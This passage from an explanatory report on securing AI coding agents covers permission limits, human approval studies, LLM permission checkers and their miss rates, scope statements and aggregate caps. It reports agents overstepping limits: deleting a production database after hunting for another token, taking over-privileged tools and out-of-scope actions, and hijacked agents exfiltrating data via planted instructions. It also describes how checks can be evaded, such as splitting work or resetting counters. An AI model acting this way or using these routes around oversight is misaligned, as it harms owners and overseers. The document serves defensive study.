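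Both examples come from a short simulation with parameters chosen to make the behaviour visible, and Parkinson and colleagues say it should not count as an empirical result. Nobody has shown that a real model would respond to the prices. The researchers propose testing this by comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer low privilege, agents that see prices, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget.

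The ceiling, a fixed rule, stopped the leak in the second example. The elastic parts only limited the hijacked agent to eight repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, which is still long enough to copy all of them. An organisation could adopt the ceiling and the time limits now and leave the pricing until somebody has tested it. The ceiling works only if every credential comes through the system that enforces it, so it would not restrict a token left in a file, like the one at PocketOS.

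### What restrictions cost

Restrictions can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates tools from one another. IsolateGPT completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and wrongly blocked up to 20% of harmless work that needed several tools. SEAgent performed nearly as well as the unprotected agent, so the amount of work lost depends heavily on the design. The elastic ceiling would also block some legitimate jobs, such as moving private code into a public repository after reading public issues, unless the owner approved an exception.

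Somebody also has to keep the rules up to date. GitHub lets its agent read most of the job's machine, but hides selected folders and limits where the agent can write. If it had used a sealed container instead, it would have had to maintain separate copies of compilers and other tools and open the firewall to more sites. Few teams appear to declare their agents' permissions at all. Madatha found declared permissions in fewer than 1% of 6,145 public agent configuration files, compared with 33% of GitHub workflows in the study. The search for declarations was unreliable and found only 31 genuine cases, so the exact share is uncertain.

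People who tire of denied requests and of maintaining permissions tend to grant everything. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows. Surapani and colleagues warn that people who are asked too often to reauthorise an agent will choose "remember my approval". Agents do use excess permissions. Parkinson and colleagues cite another study in which six of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

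The shop can avoid much of this by first denying the permissions its agent will almost never need, such as deleting audit logs or the production database. These denials will rarely block legitimate work and need little upkeep. Limits on everyday actions need more adjustment. When one blocks a legitimate task, the owner should add the specific permission for that task, with an expiry date, instead of moving the agent to a broader role. A record of wrongly refused calls would show which limits need changing.

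### What still holds if the model is hijacked

Suppose an attacker controls everything the model proposes. The table shows which restrictions would still work and what could defeat them.

| Restriction | Holds against a hijacked model? | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a prompt or rules file | No | The attacker's text |
| Tool list enforced by the agent's own software | Partly | A command line that can do the same thing |
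| One-branch limit enforced by the code host | Yes | A second credential with wider access |
| Secrets kept out of the agent's job | Yes | A shared cache or a log that contains a secret |
| Time limit on a credential | Yes, once it expires | Harm done before then |
| Ban on risky combinations | Yes, if every call passes through it | A wrong label on a tool or data source |
| Separate production account | Yes | A production role that trusts the agent's job |
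| Organisation-wide denial | Yes | A credential for the management account |

A hijacked agent may get around any of the restrictions marked "yes" by finding another credential, so their effectiveness depends on how completely the inventory covers what the agent can reach.

A hijacked agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions. The checkout agent could write a fix that passes every test but secretly sends card numbers elsewhere, working only on its own branch and without any secrets. The same permissions allow both this change and a legitimate fix, so whoever reviews the pull request has to catch it.

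## Requiring approval from a person

Requiring a person's approval prevents harm only if that person notices when a request is dangerous. Reviewers often miss dangerous requests, and how well they catch them depends partly on how many requests they see and what information each one includes.

### How often people notice a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled study of people using its coding agent, Claude Code. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

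Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's checker, a separate model described in the next section, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. It allowed only six that testers refused.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them. Fatigue may not explain the whole fall, because testers who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner and so may account for more of the later responses. Fatigue also cannot explain why testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start.

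Anthropic published the study to support making its checker the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers didn't own the code and had nothing to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a live shop. The announcement also omits how many safe commands the testers or the checker refused in the study, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Simon Willison pointed out that the checker still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production.

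Three other studies found much higher catch rates. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve an agent's commands under time pressure. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day.

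| Study | Reviewers | How common bad requests were | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paid testers | One per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers shown an ordinary prompt | 6 in 12 | 45% |
| Yan | People asked about every action | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a game about threats | About 1 in 3 | 66% |

The studies used different people and different kinds of bad request, so rarity cannot account for the whole gap. But Anthropic's study comes closest to ordinary work, where dangerous requests are rare. The game's players also expected threats and refused many safe commands, including a routine command to clear old build files, which they blocked 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

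### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people approve prompts by reflex. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them do. But if one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts, almost the same as a reviewer who reads nothing and approves them all. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it, as the August study did.

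Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They probably read plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a developer may reject one only to get a better version. The gap therefore doesn't show that people spot danger 13 times as often in plans.

Developers say they review permission requests selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the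 true figure for careful reading is probably lower. Selective reading is still a sensible use of limited attention, provided that dangerous requests are easy to recognize.

The approval rate also leaves out everyone who has stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts disabled. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically, and many of these rules cover any Python command, which can do almost anything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can neither inspect nor control much.

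People who switch off approval may still be supervising. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of uninterrupted work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users, as they gain experience, move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable interpretation of the same figures, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

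Most of these interruptions seem to be for steering the work. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the second, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also comes after the agent has started acting. That is soon enough to catch a bad edit on a branch, but the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to interrupt.

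### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to ask a person about an action depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that the action causes harm, L the loss if it does, c the share of harmful actions the reviewer catches, and k the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. With review, the harmful actions that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − c) × L, and the review itself costs k. Review is therefore worthwhile when

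p × c × L > k

Suppose an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500,000 loss, for an expected loss of $50. Reviewing it is worth $6.80 at the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6%, and $2.50 at the 5% rate found after 50 prompts.

In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision on an ordinary prompt took 16 seconds, or about $0.45 of reviewer time at $100 an hour. Asking even a tired reviewer about this action is worth that cost. If the same chance of harm put only $200 at risk, as it might for a documentation edit, the review would be worth about a quarter of a cent.

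Few organisations know p, but they can calculate the break-even value, k ÷ (c × L), above which review saves more than it costs. With a $0.45 review and a $500,000 loss, the break-even value is about 1 in 150,000 for a reviewer who catches 13.6%, and about 1 in 56,000 for one who catches 5%. The organisation then only has to judge whether harm is more likely than the break-even value.

The formula treats each request separately, although one request can reduce the attention a person gives to the next. For example, a session might have 50 documentation edits followed by the $50 action. If the agent asks only about the last action, a fresh reviewer with a 17% catch rate provides $8.50 of protection. If it asks about everything and the catch rate falls to 5%, the protection drops to $2.50, and the extra prompts use about $23 of the reviewer's time. This example assumes that the extra prompts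 cause the fall in the catch rate.

Refusing safe requests also adds to the cost of review. If a reviewer refuses 3% of them and each refusal wastes ten minutes, the average review costs about $0.50 more at the same hourly rate.

A review can be worth its cost and still leave most of the risk. At a catch rate of 13.6%, $43.20 of the original $50 expected loss remains. Denying the agent the permission removes far more of that risk, which is another reason for the shop's ban on deleting the production database. A company that could not survive a $500,000 loss should also not treat the risk of one as an ordinary $50 cost.

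Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, study where to put checks in a long task. They model the time a person needs to confirm the work, find an error and correct it, plus the time the agent needs to redo the later steps, and choose the checkpoints that minimise the total. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. But the model assumes that a check always reveals an error and that the agent can redo the work. It can help a team save time on reversible work, but the team shouldn't use it to decide when an agent should ask about a deletion.

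### Designing the approval request

The table shows five ways to make approval more useful, applied to the shop's coding agent, and how well the evidence supports each.

| Measure | Use in the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few requests | Ask only about actions graded "after approval" | Tested, with mixed results |
| Approval of plans with named targets | The plan names each file, database and environment | Small studies of plan review; named targets are an inference |
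| Display of real effects | A release request states what will change and for whom | Tested with 80 people, with promising results |
| Second approver for irreversible changes | Two people approve an email to all customers | Inference |
| Refusal when nobody answers | An unanswered release request expires | Inference |

Yan found no benefit from reducing the number of requests, although fewer requests should leave people more attention for each. One group had to approve or refuse each of the 18 actions in the simulated day. For a second group, a model handled the safer actions, leaving 10 prompts. A third group wrote its own standing rules, which left about 11. The groups approved 40%, 46% and 67% of the out-of-task requests they saw, respectively. The third group had chosen "ask me" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it still had to make most decisions itself.

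These results show that a short list of requests won't protect people who are inclined to say yes. They don't rule out a benefit for developers who face hundreds of prompts. Eighteen prompts are too few to produce the kind of fatigue Anthropic measured, and some of the out-of-task actions, such as buying $12 travel insurance, may have been welcome.

If an agent asks for approval often, staff may also turn on automatic approval to avoid the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. A safer way to reduce requests is to limit the agent to a branch or a sandbox, where it can work without asking.

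Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) had 16 developers review plans in an ordinary chat and in a tool that displays assumptions, decisions and acceptance tests as separate items to comment on. With the tool, developers asked for more tests and corrected more of the software's intended behaviour, but review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 in the chat. The study measured the quality of feedback on ordinary features and did not test whether developers caught dangerous steps.

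Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed beforehand described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or passing plans through. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter".

Agents also depart from approved plans. In the main study, agents followed 31 of the 33 commitments that developers had added with the tool, but only 11 of the 18 added in ordinary chat. The two sets of commitments differed, so the tool may not explain the whole gap. Agents missed some commitments in both sets, so an approved plan needs an enforcement point that compares each action with it. The plan should name its targets, as in "delete the database test-417 in staging", because "clean up the test databases" doesn't specify which databases or actions were approved. If the target changes after approval, the agent should have to ask again.

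The information shown in an approval request matters because dangerous commands can look routine. Players of the scalex.dev game missed "npm run analyze" more often than any other dangerous command. It runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, that script sent data to an outside server, and 64.7% of players approved the command even though the agent's history showed this just above the prompt.

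In a harder example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted instruction leads it to copy the full invoice records into a file. The agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt that shows only this step doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers compared four displays, with 20 people using each.

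| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

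Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from about 20 points better to 4 points worse. Neither of the last two displays did better than the other when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Half the requests were malicious, so reviewers who rarely see an attack would probably catch a smaller share of attacks.

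Even so, the better display is probably worth the extra time for a serious action. For the action with a $50 expected loss, cutting missed requests from 55.0% to 24.2% would reduce that loss by $15.40, and the extra 17 seconds cost about $0.47. The benefit could be much smaller in practice and still exceed that cost.

A clear display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display of an agent's work on web research tasks with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The statement of effects should therefore come from software that records what the agent did, not from the agent's own description. It should link to those records and mark anything unknown.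 For a release, the shop's request might list the changed files, state that the new checkout will reach every customer, and give the time needed to restore the old version.

A second approver helps most if the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, together they catch about 25%. Anthropic's study suggests that reviewers' mistakes can overlap. Its testers refused 137 of the 937 commands that the checker blocked (15%), but only six of the 116 that it missed (5%). Two colleagues who see the same short prompt may also miss the same danger. Before an email goes to every customer, the shop should have one person check the message and the other check the recipient list. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own.

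If nobody answers an approval request, the action should not go ahead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a pause that ends only with an explicit, recorded decision. A timer that approves the action after ten minutes would remove the review when the reviewer is busy or asleep. The automatic mode in Anthropic's Claude Code is a partial precedent. It stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If it is running where it cannot ask anyone, it ends the run.

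A refusal should also cover other routes to the same result. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject either a single action or a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that cannot delete a volume with one token may look for another token, as PocketOS's agent did when its original credentials failed.

Refusing by default can allow more damage in an emergency, such as an attack in progress at 3 a.m. The organisation can prepare by choosing a limited, reversible response that the agent may take without approval, such as disconnecting one machine for 30 minutes while calling the engineer on duty. Anything more drastic should still require approval.

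## Letting a second model approve actions

A checker is a separate model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions in place of a person. It doesn't tire as people do, and in Anthropic's study of paid testers, the checker's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length. But a checker often can't determine whether an ordinary command targets the right object, because it hasn't been given information about which objects the agent may change.

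### One action, from proposal to refusal

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a checker. In the version Anthropic documented in March 2026, many actions ran without being checked. These were reads and searches by tools that cannot change anything, commands the user had already permitted by rule, and edits to files inside the project, which were allowed because people can review them through the project's history. Claude Code suspended very broad permission rules, such as one covering every Python command. Everything else went to the checker, including other shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the machine.

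The checker received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad decision, and withheld tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the checker got worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

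In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent responded with a command to delete branches on the shared server. The checker would receive the user's request and that command. In the first stage, it would answer only yes or no to whether to block the command, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it answered no, the command would run immediately.

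If the answer is "yes", the same material goes to a second, slower stage, where the model reasons before deciding. Anthropic says the checker would block this command because the request was vague and the deletion was irreversible.

The agent then receives the refusal, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. It could delete only the local branches or ask the user what to do, so a mistaken refusal usually leads to one retry.

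After repeated refusals, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, if there is one. In March, a run with no user ended at that point. Anthropic's current documentation gives a looser rule, under which the agent keeps working without the blocked action. An organisation that runs agents overnight should therefore set its own alert for repeated refusals.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic measured the checker's errors after each stage.

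| Test set | Error | After the fast stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first stage flagged, so it can release actions but can't flag new ones. This is why adding it reduced false blocks but increased misses. Without it, the checker would have stopped about one in 12 ordinary calls.

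The 17% is a rough estimate, because it means the checker missed nine actions out of 52. If those 52 were a random sample of overeager actions, a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate (by Wilson's method) would run from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% is harder to interpret because it doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

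The interval accounts only for chance variation, and the sample wasn't random. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set, and the checker may miss those more often.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed the benefits.

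### Changes by August 2026

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since extended it to every plan. The checker now also receives information about the destination of a push, such as whether the repository is public. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives information about whether there is any. Anthropic also created a category of actions that the checker should refuse even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service.

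The default rules in Anthropic's November documentation also block the deletion of a database or other stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The PocketOS deletion fits that description, but the rule still depends on a model applying it correctly.

Anthropic hired two outside companies to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker with simulated attacks before and after the changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

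Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt-injection attempts against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The checker probably contributed little to this result, because even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models.

### Three checkers on 128 operations tasks

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) compared the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Qwen Code's *Auto Mode* documentation describes a two-stage design much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's documentation describes a checker that receives more information and normally reviews fewer actions.

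| Product | What normally goes to the checker | What the checker receives | After repeated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most actions except reads and project edits | User's messages, project instructions and tool calls | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session |
| Codex | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or its permissions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and outputs | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
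| Qwen Code | Most actions except reads and project edits | User's messages and tool calls | Asks the user after 3 in a row |

The agents had to cancel jobs, restart services, delete old build files and clean up branches. Each task had an answer key listing the objects the agent was allowed to change, and an action that named any other object counted as out of scope. For this test, Codex also needed approval for commands that changed something inside its sandbox.

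| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. The difference between the two block rates was not statistically significant for any of the three products, so the test gives no good evidence that the checkers could distinguish authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

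The figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged a different agent's actions. They also vary between runs. When the researchers resubmitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's checker, it missed 10 one time and 16 another.

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted, but the request didn't include that limit. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the checker approved. A person reading the same request couldn't have known the rule either, though a careful one might have asked whose files to delete.

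A more capable model can't infer a rule that nobody wrote down. With stronger models from the same companies, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24. This was only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the same change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

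Giving the checker more information about the targets didn't reduce misses overall. Across ten model settings in a common test, the miss rate was 58% with the usual inputs, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% with each object's current owner and status added as well. Information about who owns a file helps only if the checker is also told that other people's files are off limits.

Some harmful changes never reach a checker. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, had tested auto mode on the same 128 tasks in April and found that 81% of out-of-scope actions went through. More than a third of the changes in that test were file edits inside the project, which skip the checker. When the usual clean-up command was missing, agents often edited the file that recorded which items existed. A team that keeps infrastructure-as-code files in its repository has the same gap,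 so it needs a separate rule for edits to those files.

### How a checker can catch 89% and still miss 54%

The 54% miss rate seems to conflict with the August study, in which Claude Code's checker blocked 89% of dangerous commands. The results differ largely because the actions in the two studies were wrong for different reasons.

| Test of Claude Code's checker | What was wrong with the actions | Misses |
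|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, after the changes | Simulated attacks | 7% |
| Study with paid testers, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's overeager actions, March | Went beyond what the user had approved | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, November | Ordinary commands, wrong object | 54% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | Mistaken scope, including edits that skip the checker | 81% |

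A checker that recognises dangerous commands can catch one that sends passwords to a stranger, which is suspicious whatever the user asked for. But it can still approve a command to cancel job 4127 when the job belongs to someone else, because the command itself looks routine. The tests also used different versions of the checker, which may explain some of the variation.

OpenAI's results show a similar gap. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that Codex's checker refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, which involved sending data to the wrong place, weakening security or doing something irreversible. In the November study, a later version of the checker refused only 7% of out-of-scope actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the checker "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

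A checker's miss rate will depend on the mix of mistakes the organisation's agent makes. If a fifth were clearly dangerous commands and the rest were ordinary commands with the wrong target, Claude Code's checker would miss about 45% of the mistakes (0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 54%).

Agents make far more of these mistakes when requests are vague. In the November study, they almost never proposed an out-of-scope action when the request named its target. With the broadest requests, Claude Code and Qwen Code did so in 31% of tasks and Codex in 75%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 2,208 prompts. In runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong object 9.6% of the time when the request identified the target exactly and 75.1% of the time when the description was vaguest.

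### What scope statements change

A user can't always list every target in advance, especially for a clean-up. A scope statement is instead an explicit rule for which objects the agent may change, for example by owner, environment and project. Yang and colleagues added a scope statement to each request and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| Product | Misses without it | Misses with it | False blocks without it | False blocks with it |
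|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The rates without a statement differ slightly from the earlier ones because the checkers judged the actions again. The range for Codex covers two runs, and its drop in false blocks could be due to chance. Both misses and false blocks fell because the checkers had the rule they needed, whereas making a checker stricter would normally reduce misses but increase false blocks.

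The agents' behaviour changed even more. When the three products ran all 128 tasks again with scope statements, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 91 of 384 had ended with out-of-scope changes. Claude Code's share of correct final results rose from 25% to 94%, and Codex's from 34% to 99%. Qwen Code reached only 49%, partly because it kept trying to save notes to memory files, which it wasn't permitted to do.

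These figures are a best case, because the researchers derived the scope statements from the answer key, so each one was complete and correct. A developer might leave out the owner or name the wrong project. The study didn't test partial or mistaken statements, but it cites another experiment that clarified only the environment. Agents in that experiment still changed the wrong object in 40–49% of the runs in which they changed anything. All the study's tasks came from one deliberately ambiguous benchmark, and no attacker tried to get past the checker.

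*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) provides some independent support. Beno, who works for a company that sells this kind of checker, tested 23 models on synthetic tool calls using general rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. Adding examples of what each rule did and didn't cover raised every model's detection rate, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. One model's rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. The models that wrote the examples hadn't seen the test cases, but they had seen the rulebook used to label those cases, so this test has a milder version of the same weakness.

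A checker can also recognise that an action is out of scope and approve it anyway. In one run with scope statements, Codex's checker gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low rating for authorisation but approved 16 of them. It usually cited a small or reversible effect among its reasons. An organisation that wants a firm limit should also state that low risk doesn't excuse an out-of-scope action.

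### A scope statement for one clean-up

Suppose a developer asks the shop's coding agent to "clean up the old test databases". The developer could add this scope statement:

> Delete only databases that are in staging, owned by the coding agent and part of the checkout project. If a label is missing, ask first.

The agent finds five databases with "test" in their names and proposes to delete each one.

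| Database | Environment | Owner | Project | Decision with the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| test-417 | Staging | Coding agent | Checkout | Allow |
| test-418 | Staging | A colleague | Checkout | Block |
| test-203 | Staging | Coding agent | Payments | Block |
| test-orders | Production | Coding agent | Checkout | Block |
| test-099 | Staging | No label | Checkout | Ask |

The original request doesn't settle any of these decisions, so a lenient checker might approve all five deletions and a cautious one might refuse them all, including the legitimate deletion of test-417. The scope statement settles all five but doesn't define "old", so the agent could still delete a database it created that morning. Adding "and unused for 30 days" would prevent this.

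The checker also needs each database's labels. A command to delete test-418 doesn't show who owns the database, and Claude Code's checker doesn't receive the earlier output that listed the owner. In the common test by Yang and colleagues, checkers with a clear rule missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them.

Sending the checker every output would also expose it to planted instructions. As a compromise, Anthropic lets an organisation's own software add a note to a tool's result, and the checker receives that note. The shop could use this to pass on only the three labels. Since ordinary code can read the same labels, the shop should also enforce the limit without a model wherever the database service allows it. The scope statement would still help keep the agent from proposing the wrong deletions.

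Where the shop stores the statement also matters. Claude Code's checker follows limits that a user sets in conversation, but it can lose them when the software shortens a long session. Anthropic suggests putting project rules in CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that both the agent and the checker receive. Rules for several projects can go in a settings file, in ordinary language. However, a developer's own exception can override some of the organisation's rules in that file, so a ban on deleting production databases belongs in a permission rule that applies before the checker runs.

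Scope statements work less well when a command doesn't show what it will change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which runs whatever clean-up steps a project has defined. It might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, and a checker that receives only the command can't tell which it will do.

Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a checker a report of what happened. If the checker refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. Of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems. Of another 102 tasks, in which an ordinary-looking command ran a harmful tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of the others. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks that used a harmless tool.

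Caper can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, so it cuts off network access while a command runs. It could test a script that deletes local build files, but not one that deletes databases on a cloud service. The shop would need to run the second script against a disposable copy of the databases first, or have a person read it.

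## Limiting the total effect of unreviewed actions

The shop lets its agent delete test databases without approval if they are in staging and carry the right labels. An enforcement point can apply that rule correctly to every deletion and still let the agent delete thousands of databases in a minute, because the rule doesn't limit how many the agent can delete.

The total effect grows faster when several agents react to the same event. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000 for a company willing to have at most $250,000 at risk. A price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs, with 2.4 times the permitted amount at risk on average. With 1,000 agents, the figure was 48 times the limit. A shared budget that every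 order had to draw on kept the company within its limit in every run.

The size of these overruns depends on the simulation's settings, but real agents tend to act alike. Mohammadi also examined public test records in which agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action.

Surapani and colleagues identify a related problem, "aggregation bounds", as one of the two main gaps in agent authorisation. They focus mainly on information. An assistant allowed to read a calendar, location data, emails and contacts could infer a relationship that no single source reveals. They rated ten kinds of control against seven requirements, and this was the only one that no control fully met. Permission checks usually cover one call at a time, but the harm comes from the sequence of calls, and an agent's possible inferences are hard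 to count.

Deletions and dollars are much easier to count, provided the system keeps a record of earlier actions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) acknowledges that a planner could split a forbidden goal among sub-agents, and that a check without such a record would allow every piece.

### Where to count

The table shows seven caps the shop could use.

| Cap | Where to count | At the limit | How splitting the work can defeat it |
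|---|---|---|---|
| Objects changed per run | At the service that holds the objects | Refuse more changes and ask a person | A new run starts a new count |
| Actions per minute | At a gateway that every call passes through | Slow down or refuse calls | Each agent has its own allowance |
| Money spent | In one ledger for the whole shop | Refuse the purchase and ask the budget's owner | Many small orders each pass a per-order limit |
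| Data sent out | Where traffic leaves the network | Close the connection | Several agents each send a little |
| Running time | In the scheduler that starts the agent | End the run | The agent schedules another run |
| Number of sub-agents | In the service that starts them, across all generations | Refuse to start another | Each sub-agent starts its own |
| Permitted hours | At the enforcement point, by its own clock | Refuse until the hours begin | A job queued by day acts at night |

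The unit a limit counts matters as much as where the limit applies. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents with a step budget are advised to put several API calls into one block of code, because the whole block counts as one step. *R³-Bench* (2026) avoids this by counting each command, even when the model issues several in one turn, but it doesn't count commands that only inspect the environment or record answers. One command can delete 1,000 files, so the shop should count files when it limits deletions. A cap on bytes could stop an agent from copying the customer database, but not from copying a password, which is only a few bytes long.

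Per-session counters are easy to reset. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that count an agent's actions, or add up amounts, over a window of up to 24 hours. The history covers only one session, so a caller can start again from zero by supplying a new session identifier. Changing the rules also ends open sessions and clears their counts.

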